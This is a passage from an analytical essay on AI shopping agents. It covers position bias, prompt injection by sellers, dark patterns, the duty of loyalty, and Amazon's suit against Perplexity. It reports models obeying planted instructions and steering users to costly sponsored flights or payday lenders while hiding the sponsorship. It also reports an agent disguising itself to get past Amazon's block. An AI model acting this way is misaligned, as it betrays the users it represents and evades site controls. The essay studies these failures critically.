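When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though the leading companies' models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned, which undercuts the benefit that Gal and Elkin-Koren expected from wider comparison.

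The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that answers fastest. The buyer loses out only when a better offer comes later, but sellers would still have reason to spend on quick replies before better food.

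The order of the search results, by contrast, barely affected the leading models in the Microsoft market. GPT-4.1 chose almost evenly among three identical businesses there, although it strongly favoured the top row and left-hand column in Allouah and colleagues' shop, perhaps because agents in the Microsoft market could learn more by talking to each business before they decided. A position bias measured on one kind of page may not carry over to another.

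A buyer's agent can also reveal information about its user in conversation. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether an agent keeps to the persona of the consumer it represents and what a seller can learn when it does. They staged 720 conversations about headphones between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. In half of them, the buyer's agent received no budget, only a description of a person, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar matters or an audiophile who has spent thousands on equipment. In the other half, it received only a maximum budget and an instruction to keep it secret. Another copy of the model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

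The researchers had privately assigned each description a figure between $50 and $500. For every extra dollar in that figure, the estimate rose by $1.00 on average, compared with only 21 cents with the secret budgets. The agents kept to their personas so consistently that their behaviour revealed how much the person would spend. The student's agent asked whether a $40 step up in price was worthwhile, while the audiophile's agent asked about sound quality and technical details and did not object to the prices. Even after the researchers deleted every mention of jobs, possessions and lifestyle from the conversations, the estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar.

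Nobody in the experiment overpaid as a result, because the seller's agent had instructions to be honest and not to push expensive products. The researchers also chose the dollar figures themselves, so the close match shows that the model's estimate of what a student or an audiophile would pay agrees with theirs, and real students may differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, and a model may be unusually good at interpreting its own behavior. Even so, a buyer who tells an agent about her life probably reveals more to sellers than one who gives it only a price limit, although an agent with only a price limit has less information to use in its search.

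### False claims and hidden instructions

Some sellers will go beyond flattering wording. In the Microsoft market, Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put invented awards, fake reviews or frightening claims about their rivals in their descriptions. Other businesses used prompt injection, planting text that poses as an instruction to the agent in an attempt to take over the user's role. A model reads its user's request and a seller's listing in the same stream of text, so it can mistake part of the listing for a request from its user.

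| Model | Response to false claims | Response to planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Small | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small | Some, when the text was more forceful |
| GPT-4o and two small open models | Paid the deceptive business more often | Often sent every payment to it |

These results look more encouraging than the price equivalents that Buecheler and colleagues estimated for a single phrase. But the two experiments set different tasks. In the Microsoft market, a restaurant either met the customer's requirements or didn't, and an agent could ask whether it did. Buecheler and colleagues made the products identical except for the added sentence. Persuasive text probably matters most when the options are nearly tied, as washing machines or toothpastes at similar prices often are.

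Planted text has also worked outside simulations. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research in which specially written web pages made working search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit those of its competitors. Each seller gained by doing this alone, but as more joined in, the assistants recommended all of their products less often, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

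### Misleading pages, tested on agents and people

Most shops don't attack agents deliberately, but many use misleading designs made for human visitors. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared how often agents and people fall for these designs. Each of its 700 web tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, contained one trick that a careful visitor could avoid. The researchers generated 600 of the tasks and copied the other 100 from real websites. Two hundred experienced web users attempted a selection of the tasks without being warned about the tricks.

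| Type of trick (generated tasks) | GPT-5 | OpenAI's o3, run through the Browser-Use software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction, such as pop-ups that hide information | 96% | 86% | 44% |
| Claims about what other shoppers are doing | 89% | 60% | 18% |
| False urgency, such as countdown timers | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| Unwanted steps that look compulsory | 65% | 67% | 34% |
| Extras slipped into the order | 63% | 50% | 55% |
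| Confusing wording or layout | 51% | 56% | 23% |
| All types | 71% | 60% | 31% |

The agents completed at least 98.7% of the same tasks once the researchers removed the tricks, so they could handle the pages. People did far better than the agents on most types of trick, but about as badly on extras slipped into the order. Maya therefore wouldn't necessarily notice an unwanted warranty more often than her agent would.

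The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the agents. The designers tested each generated task on an agent and used the results to make the trick harder to avoid, so these tasks may suit agents' weaknesses better than people's. The tasks from real websites did not go through this process, and the gap on them was a little narrower, with agents falling for 55% to 71% of the tricks and people for 33%.

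Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are easier to trick. In the Qwen 2.5 VL family, the tricks worked 38.5% of the time on the smallest model and 73.7% on the largest. But part of this trend reflects competence, because a model that gets lost on a page never reaches some of the traps. The largest model completed 38.6% of its tasks. The smallest completed only 11.7%, and in roughly half or more of its attempts it neither completed the task nor fell for a trick.

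However, longer reasoning may do harm. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to reason, it closed a pop-up ad for an air fryer, calling it "classic marketing", and later bought a different fryer. With much more room, it closed the same pop-up but later reasoned that the ad might be a sign of a worthwhile product, and bought the advertised fryer.

Warnings only partly helped. Four agents completed an average of 23% of the tasks without any defence, 43% when their instructions described the tricks, and 58% when a separate model inspected each page and pointed out the trick. People completed 81% without help.

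*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang and Chen, 2025) tested 16 types of misleading design and found that people and agents fail for different reasons. People took mental shortcuts and clicked out of habit, while agents often failed to recognise the trick. Even when agents did, they tended to put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user.

### Which results hold on newer models

AI companies replace their models every few months, and most of these figures come from models that now have successors. The best evidence that the patterns last comes from Allouah and colleagues, who later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and found effects in the same directions as in the older models. The newer models still penalised sponsored products and rewarded the shop's endorsement, and they still disagreed about which positions were best. The percentages in the first table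 come from the older models.

Newer models make fewer mistakes when one option is clearly best, but the improvement is uneven. When one of eight identical products cost 1% less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it 64% of the time, version 3.7 failed 21% of the time, and version 4 almost never did. But when the difference was a slightly higher rating, version 4 failed to choose the better product in 29% of trials, compared with 7% for version 3.7. Newer models also seem to resist planted text better, judging by the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although attackers have had time to improve too.

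Other findings rest on older or narrower evidence. Buecheler and colleagues published in October 2026 but tested their full set of phrases mainly on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They also tested the set on Jev, a newer kind of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most of the phrases did not affect Jev's choices, but it still accepted a price about 15% higher for a product described as the number one best-seller with over 100,000 customers. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) used GPT-4o for four of its five questions about misleading design. Bansal and colleagues found a preference for first offers in every model they tested, but those models all date from 2025 or earlier. None of the experiments covers Muse or the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell in late 2026.

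### How closely a simulated shop resembles a real one

The simulations leave out much of ordinary shopping. Allouah and colleagues' agents saw eight products on one page. They could not open product pages or read reviews, and they stated a choice without going through a checkout. Buecheler and colleagues' models had to pick one of two products and could not ask a question, look elsewhere or decline both. Real agents can do all of these things, and some of these abilities would weaken the biases. For example, an agent that reads 200 reviews has less need to rely on a best-seller claim. But a longer task exposes the agent to more pages and tricks, and results from the Microsoft market suggest that extra options can make its choices worse.

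Most of the experiments also lack a human comparison. Allouah and colleagues tested no people in their shop, and earlier research shows that human shoppers also favour the top of a list and trust endorsements. An agent's behaviour can't be used as a substitute for a person's either. In a benchmark cited by Buecheler and colleagues, built from 31,865 real shopping sessions, the best model working from instructions alone predicted the shopper's next action correctly only 12% of the time. The results for position and labels therefore show that agents have biases, but not that Maya would choose better on her own.

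Prices in a simulated shop are fixed, whereas real sellers would respond to the agents. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models that response mathematically, using three products of high, middle and low quality. A platform hosts two of them, while an agent can reach all three and always picks the best one for its user. Even this perfect agent can lead to higher prices when the platform hosts the two better products. People comparing those two tend to underrate the difference in quality, which limits what the sellers can charge. The agent takes full account of the difference, so the makers of the better products can raise their prices if the cheap, low-quality product is a poor enough substitute. An experiment with fixed prices would record the agent's better choice but would not detect this price rise.

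Simulations are still good for testing whether a feature can change a model's choice when everything else stays the same. They are much less useful for estimating how often that happens in real purchases or how much it costs buyers. To measure this, researchers would need records of agents' real purchases, including the options each agent saw and rejected, and the companies that run the agents hold most of that information.

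### When many buyers share one model

A bias does more damage when every agent shares it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a biased agent that adds 1.30 to a product's score for a good position, but only about 0.15 for differences in price and quality. With these values, the formula for P(j) above gives the sales of two washing machines to 10,000 buyers when one machine is better value and the other has the better position.

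| How the buyers choose | Sales of the better machine |
|---|---|
| No position bias | 5,370 |
| The same strength of bias, but half the buyers favour each position | 5,250 |
| All of them use an agent that favours the other machine's position | 2,400 |

The individual buyers are equally biased in the last two rows. When their biases point in different directions, they nearly cancel out, and the better machine sells almost as well as it would to unbiased buyers. When the biases all point the same way, the better machine loses more than half its sales. The weights are assumptions chosen to match experiments like those above, and position can matter far less, as it did in the Microsoft market. People's biases don't cancel out completely, because most people look at the top of a list first, but people who choose for themselves still have much less in common than people who use the same agent.

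Sellers also gain more from exploiting a bias when many buyers' agents share it. Rewriting a title takes the same work whether it sways one buyer or a million, so extensive testing can be worthwhile if it finds a trick that works on a popular agent. If Muse responded to a rewrite as strongly as GPT-4.1 did to the desk mat's new title, the seller's share would rise by about 22 percentage points among Muse's purchases, or nearly 12 points across all agent orders at Muse's late-November share. Those extra sales could then lead to more, because they bring extra reviews, and all three models in the first experiment favoured products with more reviews.

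Changes to a shared model also reach every buyer at once. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues reran part of their experiment with the same products. The model had slightly favoured the bottom row before the change and clearly favoured the top row after it. Although no seller had changed anything, the share of one Fitbit watch fell by 25 points, and the most popular office lamp and toilet paper lost their lead to rivals.

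The same property makes a shared bias easier to repair. A provider that finds a bias in its agent can correct it for every user with one update, whereas nobody can retrain a million shoppers to look past the first row of results. But the provider has to look for the bias first, and it has less reason to do so when the bias favours products that earn it money.

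## Loyalty and conflicts of interest

A provider that earns money from a bias in its agent has a conflict of interest. It controls how the agent chooses for Maya, and it gains when the agent picks a machine that suits her less well. Brokers and estate agents have faced the same temptation for centuries. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, addresses this temptation by imposing a duty of loyalty on them.

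### What the duty requires

In American law, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as a rule against opportunism. Agents may not use their position to make a secret profit, and they must tell the principal about any conflict of interest. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has breached the duty even though the principal got the widgets at the expected price. The rule is broad because nobody can list in advance every way an agent might take advantage of a principal.

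A breach of loyalty doesn't require a loss. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because she based the decision partly on her own interest.

An agent can be helpful, meaning that it does the task the user asked for, without being loyal. In Riedl and Desai's example, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. The agent buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and never learns of the lower price. A human agent who did the same would have been disloyal.

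Loyalty also differs from obedience. Suppose Maya tells her agent to order machine B, but machine A costs £50 less and is better value for her. A loyal agent would tell her this before ordering. If the agent keeps quiet for the sake of the commission on B, it is disloyal even though it has followed her instructions exactly.

An agent can be disloyal without saying anything false, for example by correctly listing B's strengths and leaving out A's. If it misreads a noise rating while trying to serve Maya, it is inaccurate but still loyal. Agency law deals with that kind of error under a separate duty of care, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) defines as the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances.

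AI companies mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that these aims don't settle what a model should do when the user's interests conflict with those of the company that deploys it.

The CMA's worry that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" largely overlaps with the duty of loyalty. *Agentic AI and consumers* sees the risk especially in agents that optimise for engagement, sales or other commercial goals, and warns that detailed personalisation could make steering harder to see. The CMA thinks it is likely to be unlawful for an agent to steer people in ways that harm their economic interests. That test depends on the effect on consumers, whereas the duty of loyalty also forbids secret commissions that cost the user nothing.

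### How an agent comes to serve someone else

A provider earns a commission when the user buys, but it can earn advertising money just by showing or mentioning a product. Adverts can appear within the answer itself. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built and deployed a chatbot that inserts personalised adverts into its replies.

A provider that also runs a shop has a reason to favour its own products even if nobody pays it to. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, launched in April 2025, can buy products from other retailers' sites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's full shopping history. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that users don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. They describe an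 incentive to steer users towards Amazon's products but offer no evidence that Amazon does so.

Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used Sparky, its AI assistant, spent about 35% more than those who did not. Owens and Law (2026) treat this figure as a warning in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. But the gap doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, because people planning a big shop may be more likely to open the assistant.

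An agent can also favor its maker's products without any obvious payment. *The Quiet Bundling*, from the newsletter freesystems, describes a class that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build a panel of five companies' models. The agent kept appointing Anthropic's model, Claude, as chairman. This may have been a quirk of training, and nobody in the class would have needed to pay more because of it, but the same habit in a shopping agent would benefit the agent's maker.

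Providers can also instruct an agent directly through a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions placed ahead of whatever the user types. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, set out a "chain of command" in which instructions from the platform came first, then those from developers, then those from users. In one of its examples, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to talk about its own company's similar ones. Riedl and Desai do not object to this when the assistant plainly represents a seller. But an agent that claims to shop for the user while following the same instruction works at least partly for the company that deployed it.

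A provider's ethical views can also cause a conflict. In another of Riedl and Desai's cases, an agent looking for a record player chooses the more expensive of two otherwise identical offers because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the agent learned to value in training. The provider makes no money from this choice, but Riedl and Desai count it as a failure of loyalty because the user pays more for a cause she didn't choose.

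### An agent lent by the shop or brought by the user

A shop's agent and an independent one have different conflicts of interest. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, compares a platform's "bowling-shoe" agent with a user's "bring-your-own" agent.

| | Lent by the platform | Brought by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages for the user | Little to set up; access to the platform's own data and features | Can compare platforms; fits personal preferences better; more private |
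| Drawbacks | May steer towards the platform's interests; hard to inspect; ties the user to the platform | Platforms may slow or restrict it; the user may have to maintain it and pay for it |
| What the platform gains | Control, data on customers and chances to steer | Lower computing costs and less liability |

Shahidi and colleagues expect the risk of steering and lock-in to be greatest when a platform lends users an agent that specialises in one kind of purchase. But such an agent may perform best on the platform that owns it.

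The economist David Rothschild replied to the paper in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*. He thinks shops' chatbots clearly serve the business, and he expects consumers to move to assistants they control, which would deal directly with businesses' agents. Businesses might then spend their advertising money on preferred access to buyers, regardless of what those buyers want, or on improving their products and proving their quality to agents.

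Ownership in this sense accounts for only one source of bias. Few people will build their own models, so Shahidi and colleagues also count an agent as brought by the user if an AI company supplies it and the shops can't dictate its programming. Muse fits that description, but Meta hopes to collect transaction fees on the agent's purchases.

The low cost of supplying agents makes such fees likely. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so Shahidi and colleagues expect competition to limit what providers can charge for agents, unless better results require much more computing power. If it does, they suggest, providers may offer agents free with advertising or bundle them with phones or delivery services.

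### Experiments that set a sponsor against the user

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when a company's interests conflict with a customer's. They gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. A customer then asked for a flight, and the model could choose between two with comparable schedules. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much, typically $1,200 to $1,500 against $500 to $700. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

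Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when it brought up a sponsored alternative |
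|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | about 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

The two columns measure different failings. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight least often of these five models. It almost never described that flight more favourably than the one the customer had asked for, but it hardly ever mentioned the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the sponsorship more often but praised the sponsored flight in 96% of cases. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in any model's answers, so all five would have passed an accuracy check.

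The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers whose messages suggested a privileged background (64%) than to those who seemed disadvantaged (49%). Personal details that help an agent understand its user can therefore also help it judge how much she will pay. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues varied both the customer's wealth and the commission, from 1% to 20%. Most models responded to the flight's cost relative to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the size of the commission. They seem to have given more weight to the request to favour sponsors than to the money at stake.

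In some cases the sponsor sold a harmful product. When a user in financial trouble asked for help, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored payday lender 71% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated these experiments, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such a lender in all 200 of their combined trials. Ten open-weight models did so in 96% of trials.

The replication also found lower rates for some models. On average, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 45% of trials, well below the rate of about 70% implied by the original results, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model. Measurement errors can also distort these rates. At one point, the model that classified the answers ran out of space before it could reply, which made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be only 4.7%.

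A commentary on the travel site View from the Wing, *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, argues that the study shows only that models follow instructions, which is usually what people want. It also argues that the cheapest flight isn't always the best and that a wealthier traveller might gladly pay more for a better airline. The study doesn't show any company steering its customers, as the commentary points out. But the sponsors were chosen at random, which largely undercuts the point about better airlines. The instruction was also only a suggestion, and models given the same wording ranged from 28% to 83%, so a provider's choice of model affects how much its customers lose.

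Telling a model to be loyal did not reliably work either. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to act only for the customer, many recommended the sponsored flight less often but did not stop. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend it, often in more than 90% of trials. All these models now have successors, which may behave differently. A provider that adds a loyalty instruction to its system prompt would still need to test whether it works.

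### What providers say about advertising and commissions

OpenAI's stated policy rules out the behaviour that Wu and colleagues tested. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists "answer independence" among its principles, meaning that adverts do not influence what ChatGPT says. Adverts appear on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Users can avoid them by upgrading, and those on the Free plan can also opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages. In a March 2026 update, OpenAI announced trials in Canada, Australia and New Zealand and reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust. A bias that users did not notice would not change those measures.

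Other companies' documents describe similar arrangements. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared official documentation from the main assistants and found that most advertising takes the form of clearly labelled sponsored units:

| Service | Stated practice in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Adverts below answers on the Free and Go plans |
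| Google AI Overviews | Adverts above, below and in some markets within the AI summary, chosen through Google's existing auctions |
| Microsoft Copilot | Adverts in Copilot Search and Copilot Answers, drawn from existing campaigns |
| Perplexity | Product cards and purchases inside the service |

The comparison also covers assistants whose providers have committed to keep them free of adverts.

These statements mostly concern adverts around an answer, but an agent that buys things can also earn a fee on the order. A promise that adverts don't affect answers gives little assurance that such fees don't affect which shop the agent uses. Bob Hedges, the former Visa executive, told LaMontagne that AI platforms have little incentive to explain why they recommend particular products, but he thinks earning lasting trust is the better long-term strategy.

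### The case for a fiduciary duty

Someone who owes a duty of loyalty is called a fiduciary. Trustees, lawyers and many financial advisers are fiduciaries, while most shops are not. Lange argues that companies behind AI assistants should count as fiduciaries too. Applied to shopping, the argument has five premises:

1. The provider exercises its own judgment over matters that are important to the user.
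2. The user can't see how it exercises that judgment and can't adequately protect herself.
3. The provider has undertaken to act for the user, and she reasonably relies on that.
4. Anyone in this position owes a duty of loyalty.
5. A provider that earns more when its agent makes certain choices has a conflict that this duty forbids it to leave in place.

The first premise is stronger for a personal AI agent that handles many tasks than for one that makes a single purchase. A poor choice of washing machine costs Maya tens of pounds, but the agent that buys it may also read her email and manage her bills. Lange is writing about long relationships like this, in which people give an assistant more and more information and come to depend on it.

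*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) supports the second premise by comparing the user with a patient. A sick person can't judge a diagnosis and has to rely on the doctor, whose fiduciary duty makes that reliance reasonable. Maya is in some ways worse off, because a patient who has heard a diagnosis can ask for a second opinion, while Maya may never learn which machines the agent rejected.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Control and vulnerability aren't enough by themselves, since employers have much control over employees without being their fiduciaries. Lange thinks companies make the necessary undertaking by designing assistants to appear attentive and concerned for the user, which invites reliance. The undertaking is stronger when a company builds the assistant for sensitive advice, invites personal disclosures and intends it for long use. Lange thinks that a general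 assistant used for months qualifies. A company that offers to buy things for Maya has arguably undertaken even more.

The case for demanding loyalty to the user is weaker for a shop's own assistant, because a customer who talks to Sparky on Walmart's website has reason to expect a salesperson. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sally Hubbard writes that policymakers can either require agents to work for their users or make sure that users understand when an agent works for a corporation.

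Legal scholars disagree about the fourth premise. Some regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, which are those both sides would have agreed to if they had discussed the matter. On that view, a provider could perhaps avoid the duty by clearly stating that it doesn't accept it. Lange replies that courts have typically held people to such undertakings even when the small print disclaims them.

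If the fifth premise holds, the provider must eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise, it must neutralise the conflict by keeping its own interest from affecting its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. Refusing commissions would eliminate the conflict over Maya's washing machine. Keeping all information about commissions from the people and systems that rank products might neutralise it.

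Lange warns that conflicts of interest are harder to neutralise with AI than with a human adviser, whose commission is separate from the advice. A company may train a model on engagement measures that reflect both the user's satisfaction and the company's revenue, and current methods cannot easily separate the two. A fixed commission that the agent never sees should be easier to isolate, unless the provider also trains the agent on the revenue it brings in.

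Genasci Smith and colleagues turn the case into four obligations for the companies that develop and deploy agents:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's choices;
- don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else;
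- get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions.

They would start with sectors that already have fiduciary duties, such as healthcare and finance, so the first version of their scheme probably wouldn't cover Maya's washing machine. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would apply more widely, barring agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment.

### Objections to the duty

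**Someone has to pay for the agent.** According to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. OpenAI says that adverts help it offer a fast and reliable service to those who don't subscribe. A strict duty of loyalty that ruled out adverts might therefore leave poorer users with a worse agent or none.

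A biased agent can be better for the user than an expensive loyal one. In the earlier example with machine C blocked, Maya's agent chose B instead of A because it put a weight of 0.8 on commission, and she lost £30 of value. If a loyal agent charged more than £30 for that purchase, she would do better with the biased one. But she could make that comparison only if she knew how much the bias cost her, and a free agent doesn't tell her.

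Lange's version of loyalty still allows companies to make a profit and consider commercial factors, as long as they don't sacrifice users' interests to do so. A subscription would meet that condition, and a flat fee from sellers might too. If every seller paid £5 per order, the fee would add the same amount to each machine's score and leave the ranking unchanged. A percentage commission, however, pays the provider more for more expensive machines, even if every seller offers the same rate.

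A flat fee still pays the provider only if Maya buys something. If the only machine available cost £3 more than it was worth to her, an unbiased agent would advise her not to buy it. An agent that gave a £5 fee a weight of 0.8 would score the machine at −3 + (0.8 × 5) = 1 and buy it. Shops that refused to pay might also disappear from the candidate set. A subscription avoids both problems, but it gives the provider a reason to keep Maya subscribed even if she no longer needs the agent.

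**Nobody can verify what is best for the user.** Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the light in the kitchen. Shahidi and colleagues note that people often can't state such preferences fully. Rothschild adds that what looks like the agent's failure may reflect the user's uncertainty, and that the agent's result should fairly be compared with what the user would have achieved alone. If nobody can say which house was best, a court will struggle to decide whether an agent served its user's best interest.

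The duty of loyalty mostly avoids this question, because it concerns the basis of a choice more than its quality. An auditor can check whether the agent's choice changes when the commission moves from B to A without knowing which washing machine is best for Maya. Wu and colleagues did much the same when they assigned sponsors at random. Such audits have to cover many combinations of products, since the bias in Maya's agent shows only when C is missing. Lange also proposes independent reviews, records of how the company made decisions that affect users, and separate teams for commercial targets and for design.

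Owens and Law argue that if a company can't make its agent act in good faith because nobody understands how the model works, that is a reason not to deploy the agent. This argument is persuasive when the company created the conflict by taking a commission. It is less persuasive for quirks such as a tendency to pick from the top row of a page, because a loyal provider could make the same mistakes, and the duty of care already requires it to look for them.

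The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, and their reasons also apply to agents. They argued that a company whose business depends on advertising has a conflict of interest that good conduct in individual cases can't fix, and that the duty would be difficult to enforce for so many users. They also feared that calling platforms fiduciaries would make stronger measures, such as competition policy, seem unnecessary. Lange responds by limiting the duty to long relationships in which people rely on an assistant, and presents it as an addition to regulation. The limit partly addresses the concern about scale, but companies that depend on advertising would still have the conflict.

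**Software can't be an agent in law.** A legal agent agrees to act for the principal and can be sued for disloyalty. Software can do neither, and it has no assets to pay compensation. This is an objection only to claims that the software itself owes a duty of loyalty. The proposals place that duty on the companies behind the software.

It is less clear whether those companies already owe the duty. Lange believes that the relationship satisfies an existing legal test. Genasci Smith and colleagues think that American courts are unlikely to impose the duty on their own, because agency requires the principal to control the agent directly, so the paper asks Congress to legislate. The second view seems safer for now, because the strongest part of Lange's case, the undertaking, depends on how judges interpret a product's design.

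**An agent that is loyal to its user could harm other people.** Maya's agent might book tables at five restaurants and cancel four at the last minute, or lie to a seller about a rival offer. Riedl and Desai say that an AI agent's loyalty, like a human agent's, should not extend to breaking the law. They also want agents to disclose whom they represent, so that a restaurant can tell a returning customer from a bot that resells reservations.

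However, the five bookings may be legal. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring, where agents could flood employers with applications because applying would take almost no effort. Each agent serves its user, but together they make it harder for employers to find the right candidate. Requiring agents to be more loyal would not prevent this and could make it worse, so markets will need their own rules, such as booking deposits or limits on applications.

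Users' interests can also conflict. If two Muse users want the last discounted machine, Meta's agents can't get it for both. Lange leaves such cases for later work. A neutral rule, such as first come, first served, would probably be enough, because the duty forbids Meta from putting its own interests first but doesn't guarantee that every user wins. It would be harder for one company to bargain for both the shopper and the shop. Owens and Law point out that an estate agent can't represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest.

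### Whether disclosing a commission cures the conflict

In agency law, a principal who knows the material facts can consent to a conflict that would otherwise be a breach. Maya might reasonably accept an agent that earns commission, just as many people use a free mortgage broker paid by the lender. If she understands the arrangement and agrees to it, the commission is no longer a secret profit.

That consent means little unless she knows what she is accepting. If her agent says, "We may earn a commission from some sellers," she learns that a conflict exists, but not that it changed the choice of machine or cost her £30. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for consumers who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative if they dislike the terms. A user who can't see the rejected options can't easily evaluate the disclosure. In the e-book experiment by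 Salvi and colleagues, even a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference to how often people followed the model's sponsored recommendations.

A fuller statement would help more. The agent could tell Maya that B pays its provider £43, that A pays nothing, and that without the commission it would have chosen A. She would then almost certainly buy A, and the commission would do her no harm. But the provider would earn nothing, so a company that depends on commissions has a strong reason to prefer the vaguer sentence.

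It also matters when the agent discloses the commission. If the agent stops for approval, Maya can still refuse B after she learns about the commission. If it buys without stopping and discloses the conflict only on the receipt, the most she can do is return the machine. General consent given months earlier, when she installed the agent, is a poor substitute for disclosure before the purchase, because she could not have known which sellers would pay or how much.

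Disclosure can make a commission legitimate when the user understands its effect and can still choose differently. But disclosure doesn't remove the provider's incentive to favour the seller that pays, so a provider that relies on disclosure alone has to show that the commission doesn't affect the ranking.

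## Access to platforms and the power of agent providers

Even an agent that takes no commission can buy only from shops that allow it. Amazon has blocked agents from several AI companies, including agents acting for Amazon customers.

A shop can detect and block agents. If an agent gets past the block, the shop can ask a court to stop the company behind it. Amazon has tried both against Perplexity, an AI start-up, and the resulting case is the main American test of whether a platform may shut out an agent sent by its own customer.

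### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

Amazon dates the dispute to November 2024. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) writes that Perplexity was then buying goods for its users through a few Amazon accounts it managed itself. This feature, "Buy with Pro", could make returns difficult because the user didn't own the account. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms.

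Perplexity later released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. In August 2025 Amazon found the Assistant working inside customers' accounts. Browsers normally identify themselves to each site with a line of text called a user-agent string. Comet's string identified it as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not easily tell the Assistant from a person. Perplexity refused to change this. Amazon put up a block, but Kaba writes that a new version of Comet bypassed it within 24 hours.

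Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone. Amazon relied on two hacking statutes, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart, the CDAFA. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

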